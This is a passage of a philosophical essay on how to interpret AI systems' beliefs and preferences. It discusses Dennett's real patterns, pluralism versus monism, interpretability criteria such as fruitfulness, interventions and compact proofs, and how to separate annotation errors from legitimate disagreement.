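Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system's beliefs and desires just are whatever the best interpretation of it assigns. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this program to Davidson and Lewis in the 1970s. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson set a harder problem, in which the interpreter knows only how the person behaves.

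Daniel Dennett's version is the intentional stance. To predict what a system will do, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and assume it will act accordingly. If this works reliably, Dennett held, the system has beliefs, and there is no further fact to find. The system doesn't need a history of natural selection or training, so Swampman could have beliefs at once, although Davidson himself denied this.

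Two interpretations may tie for best. Davidson expected such ties, but compared them to measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thought that equally good interpretations could differ in more than notation.

Dennett explained why in *Real Patterns* (1991), using pictures of black and white bars with different amounts of random noise added. Someone could send such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, but it can be shorter to describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. If there is too much noise, no shorter description exists, and the picture no longer contains the pattern. Two people can also pick out different patterns in the same data, each accepting a different set of exceptions.

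We can apply the test to the cycling assistant. Suppose it chooses between two routes 1,000 times. One observer says that it prefers the shorter route, and another that it prefers the flatter one:

| | Choices | Shorter rule correct | Flatter rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | 700 | 650 | 650 |
| Rules disagree | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

Listing the choices takes 1,000 bits, one for each. For someone who already has a map of the routes, a rule that is right 80% of the time reduces this to about 722 bits, which record where the rule fails. Writing out "choose the shorter route" at eight bits per character adds 192, for a total of 914. The rule about flatter routes gives the same total. A rule that the assistant prefers the route whose name comes first in the alphabet, if it were right 500 times, would not reduce the original 1,000 bits at all.

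Both observers have found real patterns, and each risked being wrong. Neither pattern is a translation of the other, because the two lead to opposite predictions 300 times. Dennett held that in a case like this there might be no deeper fact about which preference the system really has.

A monist will suspect that the observers haven't looked hard enough. Perhaps the assistant chooses the faster route, and travel time depends on both length and hills. If that rule were right 990 times, the description would shrink to about 265 bits, and the first two rules would look like rough approximations. Such disputes often end this way, and people who can examine an AI system's computations are more likely to find the third rule than people who can only watch the system. But there may be no third rule. Even if there is, a cyclist with bad knees and no timing data can keep using the flatter-route rule,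 as long as she expects it to fail about one time in five.

### Which beliefs does an AI system have?

Chalmers wants researchers to identify an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a network isn't enough, because the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding a whole proposition isn't enough either, because a bank's system that represents "this group is often denied loans" could believe this or have it as a goal. He proposes "thought logging", in which another system would keep a running list of these attitudes.

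He calls himself an explanatory pluralist. A description of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than a list of beliefs and goals, but the list can give reasons for the behaviour and show similarities that are hard to see in the details. He also thinks that "belief" covers several notions, so arguments about which systems *really* believe things are partly about what the word means.

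People can still get these attributions wrong. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the GPT-J model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when later researchers gave it a prompt beginning "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. Someone who attributed to the model the full belief that the tower was in Rome should have expected it to. Both results fit the more modest attribution that the edit changed how the model continues text about the Eiffel Tower but not text about Rome. We might be able to keep the word "belief" by using it more loosely, but that wouldn't change how the model responded to the prompt about Rome.

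### Being wrong without a ground truth

Kevin Carlson's essay for the Topos Institute, *The Sun is Good* (2025), denies that there is any "ground truth" to compare models with, which seems to rule out settling such questions by appeal to the world. Following Schopenhauer, he thinks the world in itself isn't divided into objects, and that we find objects only in our models of it. But he doesn't think every model is as good as any other. If someone believed vaccines cause autism, he would present observations that count against the belief and argue that it is inconsistent with reasonable quantitative models.

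Carlson's longest example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who disagree about wearing sunscreen every day. Bob cites studies, and Alice cites people she knew who tanned and died of skin cancer. Beneath these arguments, Alice wants Bob to show that he cares about her by listening, while Bob hates feeling forced into things and has an almost religious sense that the sun is good. Carlson thinks the conversation would go better if they made these models explicit. He wants software to help people write down their models and translate between them, without making everyone use the same one.

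*Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (2023), an earlier essay from the institute, uses "ground truth" to mean a full mathematical model that is too large to solve but can serve as a standard for simpler approximations. This is compatible with Carlson's view, since this ground truth is itself a model and could also be wrong.

Carlson is right that people compare descriptions with other descriptions. Even a thermometer reading is a number that somebody has to interpret. But an observation has an advantage over other descriptions, because the person who decides what to measure doesn't decide the result. If researchers follow two groups of children, one vaccinated and one not, the rates of autism in the groups don't depend on what the researchers believe. Without this difference, a disagreement between two consistent models could end only when one side gave up. Similarly,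 Alice and Bob may come to understand each other and discover that they were mostly arguing about affection, but this won't change Bob's risk of skin cancer.

### Can a convenient goal save any answer?

Even if observations can refute an interpretation, someone may be able to keep defending it by changing their goals. The person defending "15 km away" could say that they now want a scenic route. If nobody may criticize anyone's goals, this defence will always work, and the pluralist's position will amount to relativism.

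Putnam described the extreme case in a passage that Bas van Fraassen quotes. He considers a theory that is consistent, simple and correct about everything we could observe, and that implies there are infinitely many things. A theorem of logic guarantees that some collection of objects, as large as the world, makes the theory true. If we pair those objects one by one with pieces of the world and interpret the theory's words to match, the theory is true of the world. Someone whose goal is to make the theory true can therefore do so by choosing this interpretation, without examining the world.

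Goals can also be so undemanding that they are always met. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* proposes that a robot's mental model is good if it predicts its own future state and contains enough information to show whether the robot has achieved its objective. Let *f*(*w*) be the state of the model when the world is in state *w*. The world changes according to *T* and the model updates according to *t*. The first condition is then *f*(*T*(*w*)) = *t*(*f*(*w*)), which means that updating the model gives the same result as observing the world again after it changes. For example, a cyclist riding at 15 km/h towards a town 12 km away by road can subtract 5 km after twenty minutes and get 7 km, which should match the distance on the map from her new position. A model that keeps track of nothing also meets this condition, because it has only one state, so both sides of the equation are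 always equal. It fails the second condition only if the objective depends on something in the world, such as whether the cyclist has arrived, and someone who doesn't care about arriving has no such objective here.

A pluralist should admit part of this. If somebody wants to take the scenic route, and it is 15 km long, the answer is true when he interprets it as the length of that route. But his goal doesn't make the answer true for anyone else. The woman who asked how far she had to ride still has 12 km to go, and the assistant misled her. Similarly, a company that sold the assistant to an ambulance service couldn't excuse a wrong distance by finding a walker for whom it was correct.

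Other people can also check whether somebody has the goal he claims. A lover of scenic routes will have asked about them before and will be willing to ride the extra 3 km. Someone who mentions them only after the answer has failed is instead trying to avoid admitting a mistake. Making people state their goals before they see the result would expose him, but it wouldn't stop a company from choosing an easy goal at the start, such as matching recorded times for rides in open country. The ambulance service can criticize that goal by pointing to its own, which is to reach patients quickly, including those across an estuary.

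A relativist might accept the collapse and say that the rambler and the ambulance service are each right from their own standpoints. The standard objection, that "everything is relative" must itself be only relatively true, doesn't work against someone who makes the claim only about AI outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more awkward problem for relativists, who have trouble explaining what is left of a disagreement if both sides can be right. If the company says that its assistant gave the service the correct distance and the service denies it, they are arguing about the same distance, and one of them is wrong.

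### Is pluralism just monism in several notations?

Pluralism can also collapse into monism, the view that there is only one correct interpretation. In many of the cases where two people were both right, we can translate one person's account into the other's. Kilometres convert to logarithms, Carnap's count to the Polish logician's, and the passenger's speeds to those of the person on the platform. A monist will say that each case has one correct account, written in more than one notation. If every good interpretation translates into a single base description, pluralism amounts to little more than a choice of notation.

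For those three cases the monist is largely right. But when two descriptions can each be translated into the other, the translations don't show which one is the base. Even realists can decline to choose. Hartry Field, in *Realism and Relativism* (1982), defended a world that exists independently of minds without accepting that it has only one true and complete description. Putnam later returned to realism, but according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he still rejected the idea of a uniquely correct representation because he thought different but equivalent descriptions were fundamental to science.

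The two rules for the cycling assistant are a harder case for the monist. A complete physical description of the assistant and the roads would contain all 1,000 choices, and we could use it to work out how well each rule does. In that sense both rules come from the same base. But nobody could work out one rule's predictions from the other's, just as nobody could derive a map of footpaths from a map of soils, even though both maps describe the same landscape. So even if the world has only one complete description, there may still be two good answers to what the assistant prefers.

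To rule this out, the monist needs a theory that takes the complete description and assigns exactly one content to each state. Lewis hoped the physical facts about Karl would determine his beliefs at least fairly closely. Chalmers thinks a complete theory of content, combined with full knowledge of an AI system's algorithm and environment, would let us work out its attitudes, but he says we have nothing close to such a theory. Some of the main candidates base a state's content on what it correlates with and others on what it causes, so they could assign different contents to the same state. If somebody found a theory that combined them and always gave a single answer, and had good reason to prefer it to its rivals, that would settle the question in the monist's favor.

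Until then, whether two interpretations are equally good depends on how they perform, and a tie may not last. Suppose that over the next 1,000 choices the shorter rule is right 900 times and the flatter rule only 600. Listing the flatter rule's failures would take about 971 bits, and with the rule added, the description would be longer than a plain list of the choices. The second observer's pattern would then no longer exist by Dennett's test, and the cyclist with bad knees should stop relying on it.

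## What can rule out an interpretation whatever the goal?

The rule that the assistant prefers flatter routes failed because it mispredicted choices nobody had seen when the observer proposed it. A bounded pluralist needs limits like this, which rule out an interpretation for everyone. Under the main candidates, a good interpretation should predict new cases, predict the effects of interventions, connect to the system by a fairly simple mapping, leave room for the system to be wrong, and still hold when translated into another notation.

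### Predicting new cases

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of success for explanations of neural networks. An explanation's accuracy is the probability it gives to the data researchers fitted it to, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data they didn't yet have. Anyone can get perfect accuracy by choosing an interpretation after seeing the data, as the defender of the scenic route did, so fruitfulness is much better evidence for an interpretation.

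Suppose a researcher labels a state in the cycling assistant "road distance" after checking it only in open country. She then finds that its value for the village across the estuary is far below the 30 km by road. Her label has failed for the auditor who wants to forecast mistakes, the developer who wants to fix them and the ambulance service alike, although their goals affect how much the failure matters to them.

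Testing new cases can't rule out an interpretation that differs from the right one only in cases nobody has tested. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Similarly, a state that has passed every test for representing road distance could equally represent "road distance until the end of 2030 and straight-line distance after that".

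Someone also has to choose the new cases. Another thousand successful rides in open country would support only the label "road distance in open country". The ambulance service could accept that label as true and still find it inadequate.

### Predicting interventions

A label can predict new cases correctly even if the network never uses the state it describes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore call an explanation faithful if it gives the right outputs and its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer.

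Suppose a network correctly multiplies 17 by 24. It might add 17 × 20 to 17 × 4, which is 340 + 68, or add 24 × 10 to 24 × 7, which is 240 + 168. Both give 408, so we can't tell from the output which method the network uses. But only the first method has 340 as an intermediate value. If the network uses that method and a researcher changes an activation that seems to hold 340 to 350, the answer should become 418.

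This kind of test excludes explanations based on activity that the network ignores. It doesn't show what the 340 refers to, which could be eggs or euros. To find that out, a researcher has to vary something outside the network, as she did by choosing a village across an estuary. Several accounts of the same computation can also pass the test. For example, one small XOR network had 159 perfect mappings.

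The researcher chooses which values to change and by how much. Changing 340 to 350 keeps the activation within its usual range, while changing it to a billion might produce behavior that never occurs in normal use. An engineer worried about hardware faults might still want to know how the model behaves after the larger change.

### Limiting the mapping

A limit on complexity would exclude both the grue-like label, which needs an extra clause about 2030, and the unrestricted maps behind the non-linear representation dilemma, which can contain a whole algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary. They score an explanation *E* by log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), where Acc(*E*) is its accuracy and *k*(*E*) its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

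For example, suppose an explanation predicts whether the assistant's estimate for each ride will be too high or too low, and gives each prediction a probability of 95%. Correcting one wrong prediction adds log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 4.2 bits, to the score. At eight bits per character, the words "except in Alder" subtract 120 bits, so adding them to excuse a single wrong prediction lowers the score. The words "except across water" subtract 152 bits, but if they correct 50 predictions they add about 212 bits, for a net gain of about 60. The developers learn something about the assistant from this second exception.

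Two very different explanations can both be hard to vary, because each only has to be better than explanations similar to it. Measures of complexity can also differ in which explanation they rank as simpler. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss parsimony (the number of things an explanation mentions), conciseness (its length in bits), and the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation.

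Sparse autoencoders show why the choice between parsimony and conciseness matters. These are small networks that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Suppose one list has 1,024 features, so naming each one takes 10 bits, and describing a certain activation takes three features. A second list has about a million features, so naming each one takes 20 bits, but describing the same activation takes only two. The second description is more parsimonious because it uses fewer features, but the first is more concise because it takes 30 bits instead of 40.

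According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, switching from counting features to counting bits stopped features from splitting needlessly into narrower ones and gave researchers a principled way to choose the length of the feature list. It also made the explanation unique, but only for people who agree to count bits.

### Leaving room for mistakes

A state that represents something should be able to represent it wrongly. Suppose someone labels the assistant's distance state "whatever distance the network last stored here". The label is short, and no new case or intervention could refute it, because it makes the state correct by definition.

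Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude such labels with a condition from Harding. Besides carrying and using information about a property, the network must be able to misrepresent that property. A researcher can test this by copying the activation for a town 30 km away into a run about a town 3 km away. If the assistant now estimates two hours instead of twelve minutes, the researcher has made it treat a near town as a distant one.

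The test can't distinguish road distance from straight-line distance, since the state would be wrong about either. The requirement doesn't favour anyone's goal, but it presupposes a standard for what counts as a mistake and doesn't supply one. In a teleosemantic theory, that standard comes from the system's training, while for the cyclist it comes from what she wants to know.

### Surviving translation

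People can also mistake a feature of their notation for a feature of the world. Temperature is a simple example:

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water freezes | 0 | 32 | 273.15 |
| Cellar | 10 | 50 | 283.15 |
| Living room | 20 | 68 | 293.15 |
| Water boils | 100 | 212 | 373.15 |

"Water boils at 100 °C" is true at sea level and stays true when we translate it as "water boils at 212 °F". "A 20 °C living room is twice as hot as a 10 °C cellar" fails the same translation, because 68 °F is not twice 50 °F. The two-to-one ratio comes from the notation, since the Celsius scale happens to put zero where water freezes. On both scales, the living room is twice as far above freezing as the cellar, by 20 degrees to 10 in Celsius and 36 to 18 in Fahrenheit. On the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the living room is only about 3.5% hotter than the cellar.

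The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall gave a general version of this test in their theory of institutions, which they developed in the 1980s because programmers were using so many different logics. An institution consists of vocabularies, the sentences that people can write in each vocabulary, the situations those sentences could describe, called models, and a rule for which sentences hold in which models. A translation φ turns each old sentence *e* into a new sentence φ(*e*). It also works backwards on models, so that a model *M* in the new vocabulary can be read as a model *M*|φ in the old one. Goguen and Burstall required that, for every *e* and *M*,

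*M* ⊨ φ(*e*) if and only if *M*|φ ⊨ *e*,

where ⊨ means that the sentence on the right holds in the model on the left. In other words, a translated sentence holds in a model exactly when the original holds in that model read back into the old vocabulary.

Let *M* be the Fahrenheit column of the table. Reading it back gives the Celsius column. "The living room is at 20 °C" holds in the Celsius column, and its translation, "The living room is at 68 °F", holds in *M*, as required. Suppose a translator leaves "has twice the number of degrees" unchanged. The living room has twice the cellar's number of degrees in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so the translation breaks the rule. Changing the phrase to "is twice as many degrees above 32" repairs the translation, but makes it obvious that the comparison depends on a zero point.

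The same mistake is possible with a network. Its internal distances can change while its outputs stay the same, so a claim that two towns are "twice as far apart" inside it may reflect only the choice of units. A claim that swapping the two towns' activations changes the answer from one hour to two would still hold if those distances changed.

A claim can survive translation and still be false. If "15 km away" is false, so is "9.3 miles away". Putnam's permuted interpretations also pass the translation test, because they preserve the truth value of every sentence.

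What survives depends on which translations we allow. If we allowed squaring, Celsius temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 would become 100, 400 and 900. The order would survive, but the two equal steps of 10 would become steps of 300 and 500. If we care about equal steps, we have a good reason to exclude squaring. Mixing equal amounts of water at 10 °C and 30 °C gives water at very nearly 20 °C, so the steps correspond to something anyone can check.

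### Many languages built by one method

Translations are easier to check if people write them down. The Topos Institute, which published Carlson's essay about Alice and Bob, is developing software for this. *GATlab* (Lynch, Brown and colleagues, 2024) described a programming tool that lets a user define a map between two mathematical theories and uses it to convert models of one into models of the other. CatColab, a web app for building models together, is meant for a wider range of people. *Introducing CatColab* (Topos Institute, 2024) announced a very early first version that October.

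In public health, for example, a single modelling language may not be enough. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) recounts how developers of an earlier tool, Catlab, worked with Petri nets, diagrams that can show a healthy person and an infected one becoming two infected people. Osgood and Li, epidemiologists who had helped run COVID modelling in Canada, pointed out that people in public health more often use stock and flow diagrams, which show how groups grow and shrink. Each kind of diagram can do things the other can't, so the epidemiologists and the Catlab team built software for stock and flow diagrams.

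Carlson explains in his essay for the Topos Institute that CatColab offers a single way of constructing languages, precise enough to describe translations between them, rather than choosing one language for everyone. A language's theory specifies its kinds of objects and arrows and how arrows combine. In a language for causes, each arrow could have a plus or minus sign. If rain reduces cycling and cycling reduces car traffic, the two minus signs combine to make a plus, so rain increases car traffic. Translating this into a language without signs preserves the claim that rain affects car traffic, but not whether rain increases or reduces it.

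This approach excludes models that break their own language's rules and translations that don't respect the structure. It doesn't exclude a well-formed model that is false, such as one with an arrow from vaccines to autism. One method also doesn't suit every language equally well. In CatColab's original design, every kind of object forms a category, a collection whose arrows can be joined end to end. Patterson (2026) acknowledges in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, a design proposal for CatColab, that many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, don't usefully fit this design. He proposes a simpler kind of model, based on sets, to work alongside it.

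Carlson used CatColab to draw Alice's and Bob's models of sunscreen. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) describes work on connecting CatColab to a physics simulator. *Why build a categorical model?* (Hosgood, 2026) reports on a workshop that applied the same kind of mathematics to global health. Hosgood argues that building such a model is useful but complex, and much easier with the right tools. These are demonstrations and a case study. Finding out whether written translations help people catch mistakes would require comparing groups working with and without them.

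### Levels of abstraction

To translate between two descriptions, people need to know what each one describes. Floridi's method of levels of abstraction, set out in a 2008 article, requires them to state this. A level of abstraction is a finite set of observables. Each observable is a variable with a type (the kind of value it can take) and an interpretation (what it stands for). The cyclist's level might contain road distance in kilometres and riding time in minutes, while the engineer's contains straight-line distance in kilometres and signal strength in decibels.

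Stating the type can matter a great deal. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton seconds, a unit less than a quarter as large.

One of Floridi's examples is a hospital that becomes a school. Whether it is still the same building depends on why someone is asking. It is the same building for a person who wants directions, because the relevant observable is location, but not for a person who wants to know what goes on inside, because the relevant observable is then function.

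Floridi denies that this is relativism. Once the level is explicit, people can compare it with other levels and judge how well its descriptions fit the data and serve the purpose. Someone who needs directions has chosen the wrong level if they look up the building's function. If they look up its location but misread the map, they have made a mistake whatever the level.

This is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it ranks levels only by how well they serve a given purpose, without ranking the purposes themselves. The company that wants only to match rides in open country has chosen a suitable level for that aim. Under Floridi's method, the company must disclose that it records only straight-line distance, which the ambulance service can then object to.

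### Trying the standards on real networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote their standards partly because two teams had given contradictory explanations of how networks combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of shuffling five cards, into one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step and make predictions that could fail. They then compare explanations that meet these conditions by their "explanatory virtues", of which they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important.

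They used the virtues to grade four methods, though the grades are their own judgments rather than experimental results. Grouping similar activations scored poorly because it doesn't trace causes. Sparse autoencoders did better, but researchers can often add features without a clear reason, so the explanations may be easy to vary. Circuit explanations are causal and testable but seldom explain several tasks with the same parts. Compact proofs, the method they found most promising, turn an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation gives a high minimum and a proof that takes much less computation than trying every input.

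Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs on the disputed task in 2024. For networks that combined shuffles of five objects, their own, more complete explanation gave a proof that was about three times faster than trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is encouraging because the test separated rival explanations without anyone having to judge their appeal. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger networks.

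*A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) applies Floridi's method to claims that a system's symbols mean something. An auditor must declare what kind of meaning is in question, what each symbol should mean and how to measure errors. She must also keep the system's own mechanisms separate from her instruments, so a probe she trained herself doesn't count as part of the system. The audit gives a profile instead of a single score. It covers how accurate single symbols and combinations are, what happens when a mechanism is disabled, why training kept that mechanism, and how well the meanings withstand disturbances and combine.

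One test of the audit used a small network that moves to points on a plane in response to commands. RED means the point (8, 8), and WEST means one unit to the left, so RED WEST should lead to (7, 8). The network trained on six of the eight combinations of a colour and a direction, but not on RED WEST. When given that command, it went to about (7.52, 8.26), which is 0.58 from the target and just outside the permitted 0.5. Adding its responses to RED and to WEST would have given a point only about 0.12 from the target. The network was accurate on both words but failed to combine them, which a score of seven commands out of eight would not have shown.

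When Quigley and Maynard stopped the network from processing the second word, all seven commands that had succeeded now failed. They still didn't conclude that training had kept this mechanism because it led to success, since checking that would require retraining the network with different rewards.

They also audited word2vec, an old set of word vectors, against two sets of human ratings. One set measures how related words are, so "coffee" and "cup" score highly, and the other measures how similar words are. About 78% of the words were within the permitted error for relatedness, but only 55% were for similarity. So the answer to whether word2vec captures the meaning of words depends on which ratings the auditor picks. Neither trial involved a current language model, whose training history would be far harder to examine.

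### Who chooses the tests?

A relativist can object that all these limits depend on goals, because somebody must decide which interventions matter, how much error to allow and how to measure simplicity. If the RED WEST limit had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, the network would have passed. Shuffling word2vec's vectors among the words cut its agreement with human judgments from 79% to 50%, while removing the ten main directions in which the vectors vary cut it only to 74%. Only the shuffling met the threshold of ten percentage points that Quigley and Maynard had set as the smallest effect that counts.

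Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They hold that the best explanation depends on what its users already understand and what they want to do with it. They also quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that we can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

Quigley and Maynard reply that changing the standard doesn't change the system, just as changing the fixed points of a thermometer's scale doesn't change what it measures. Their proof is short because they already require descriptions of the system to leave out the auditor's choices. The result mostly restates that requirement, but it is useful. The network stopped 0.58 from the target whether the limit was 0.5 or 0.6, and an auditor who reports the distance lets other people apply their own limit. Quigley and Maynard also want auditors to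 justify limits by the consequences of error and to set them before seeing the results. In the trial with the plane, they didn't declare most of the limits, so the measurements without declared limits are only descriptive.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply more ambitiously with a version of Putnam's argument for scientific realism. Putnam argued that the success of scientific theories in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Likewise, it would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation predicted a network's activations at every layer and the effects of interventions but had nothing to do with how the network works. They conclude that each network contains one ideal explanation for researchers to find.

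The argument supports the claim that an explanation is roughly true much better than the claim that it is the only correct one, because both accounts of the five-neuron XOR network predicted its behavior perfectly. It is also weaker if researchers tried many explanations and kept the one that worked. Van Fraassen similarly compared science to natural selection, arguing that the success of its theories is no miracle because people discard the theories that fail.

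The choice of language for measuring simplicity has a limited effect on the result. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a fixed number *c* such that the shortest description of anything in one is at most *c* bits longer than in the other, since *c* bits are enough for a program that translates between them. This difference is negligible for very long descriptions, but for a 200-bit rule, *c* could be larger than the length of the rule itself.

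Finally, some interpretations lose however people weigh the criteria. Suppose three rules predict the cycling assistant's choice of route:

| Rule | Wrong predictions | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The faster route, by a formula for length and hills | 1% | 600 bits |
| The shorter route | 20% | 192 bits |
| The route first in the alphabet, with a list of exceptions | 25% | 2,000 bits |

A developer who needs accuracy will choose the rule about speed, and a cyclist who wants something easy to remember may prefer the rule about length. The rule about length is more accurate and shorter than the alphabetical rule, so nobody who cares only about accuracy and brevity has a reason to choose the alphabetical rule, however they weigh the two.

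Adding criteria makes it harder for one rule to beat another on all of them, and someone could rescue the alphabetical rule by adding a criterion that explanations should mention route names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would answer that a virtue has to make an explanation more likely to be true, and mentioning route names doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity does. Someone who gives no weight to simplicity can keep the label "road distance until the end of 2030 and straight-line distance after that" for several more years. If the state still tracks road distance in January 2031, she will have to drop the label or pick a later date.

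## What can be checked when the terms are contested or evaluative?

If someone labels a state "road distance", other people can test the label with a map. They have no similar reference for checking whether a decision is fair, an answer is harmful or a machine is intelligent, and competent people who agree on the facts still disagree about these questions.

Suppose an ambulance service has one spare vehicle and asks an AI assistant where to base it. Average waits, in minutes, would be:

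| Base | Town (19,000 people) | Village (1,000 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 8 | 40 | 9.6 |
| Village | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Old depot | 12 | 52 | 14 |

The assistant answers that the village is the fairest base. This is true if "fair" means that people wait equally long wherever they live. It is false if "fair" means that every person's minutes count the same, because the town has the lowest overall average wait. The depot is not the fairest under either meaning. Someone could still call it fairest because it would keep its staff in work, but that would be fairness to the staff, not to patients.

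In this example, "fair" works much like "12 km away" because the managers listed its possible meanings in advance. People who use words like "fair" rarely do that.

### Separating mistakes from disagreements

Developers often train and test AI systems on items that people have labelled, for example as "harmful" or "harmless". When labellers disagree, developers commonly keep the majority's label and treat the others as noise. This is monism in practice, since it treats each item as having exactly one correct label. Accepting every label as correct would be no better, because people sometimes misread an item or click the wrong button.

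In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreements by asking annotators for reasons. The annotators read a short passage and decided whether it made a statement true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four people labeled 500 items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Each person could give an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

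In one item, the passage said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the passage says only how low the price can go. One chose "entailment" for a reason that all four later rejected. The fourth chose "contradiction" because the passage says 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but later rejected this reason even though two of the others accepted it. The rule therefore counts "contradiction" as an error, while a majority vote of the other annotators would have kept it.

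The annotators had given the 500 items 878 distinct labels, and the rule marked 129 of those labels (about 15%) as errors. Much of the disagreement remained, with the average number of labels per item falling from 1.76 to 1.50. Letting the other annotators decide would have removed 236 labels instead of 129.

The rule usefully avoids assuming that each item has one right answer. But it tests whether people stand by their reasons, which isn't quite the same as whether the reasons are good. An annotator who never backs down makes no errors by this rule, and a timid one may abandon a good reason after seeing three people disagree.

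Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether AI models could find the errors. Each system ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and the rankings were scored by average precision, which is higher when the real errors are closer to the top. A random ranking scores about 14.7%. GPT-4, given the annotators' reasons, scored 31.3%. Ranking labels by how many times the other annotators had approved the reasons for them scored 46.5%. But the two methods were almost equal in their 100 most suspicious labels, which included 46 errors for GPT-4 and 47 for the ranking by approvals.

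Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families write the reasons as well as judge them. Three of the four models gave reasons for all three labels on every item. Judging the reasons afterwards helped somewhat, and the best setup reached an average precision of 26.8%. That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because GPT-4 judged reasons that people had written. All these models are old now, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

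Zuo and colleagues also removed the labels that a model rejected and used the rest to train a small model, RoBERTa, to predict how 100 other people had labelled similar items. When Llama's 70-billion-parameter model judged the labels, RoBERTa's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.62 to 0.68. Removing the labels that the annotators had withdrawn lowered it to 0.61. But another measure, which compares the full spread of predicted labels with the real one, got slightly worse after Llama's filtering. The 100 people's labels had not gone through a second round, so they presumably include mistakes, and a model could match them better by reproducing those mistakes.

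The same problem affects a competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which tests how well systems learn from disagreement. It uses only the first round of VariErr labels, from before anyone had withdrawn one. A system that predicted those labels perfectly would also predict the 129 errors.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement. In their basic model, the label *Y* that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

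*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ,

where *μ*ⱼ is the true label, *β*ⱼ is error due to the difficulty of the item, *ρ*ᵢ is error due to the annotator's lasting habits or lack of knowledge, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ is a passing lapse. For example, someone who knows little medicine may wrongly reject a claim about vitamin D every time she sees it, while someone who is tired may get an easy question about Venus right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Asking people the same question twice helps to tell these apart.

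A second version of the model lets the true label differ from person to person, which may suit tasks such as recognizing hate speech. Chew and colleagues offer a test of which version better fits a set of labels, and they found evidence of all these sources of error in the VariErr data. Such a test can show that a disagreement is stable but not that it is legitimate, since two people who have believed different rumours about vaccines for years will also disagree consistently.

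Developers still benefit from knowing where the disagreement comes from. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a small test on human annotators to estimate how ambiguous a task is, and separates this ambiguity from errors particular to a model. Better training may reduce those errors, but it can't remove ambiguity in the task.

### Do truths about values support one another?

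When nobody can measure the right answer, we could still check whether a system's answers fit together. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that truths form a connected web that lies don't fit into. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that these connections are more helpful in geography than in ethics.

Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single *x*. Suppose we know that the *x* isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. We can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. If a source contradicts this, we know that something is wrong. In principle, a language model could fill gaps and correct mistakes in its training data in the same way. Queloz thinks that current training encourages this only indirectly.

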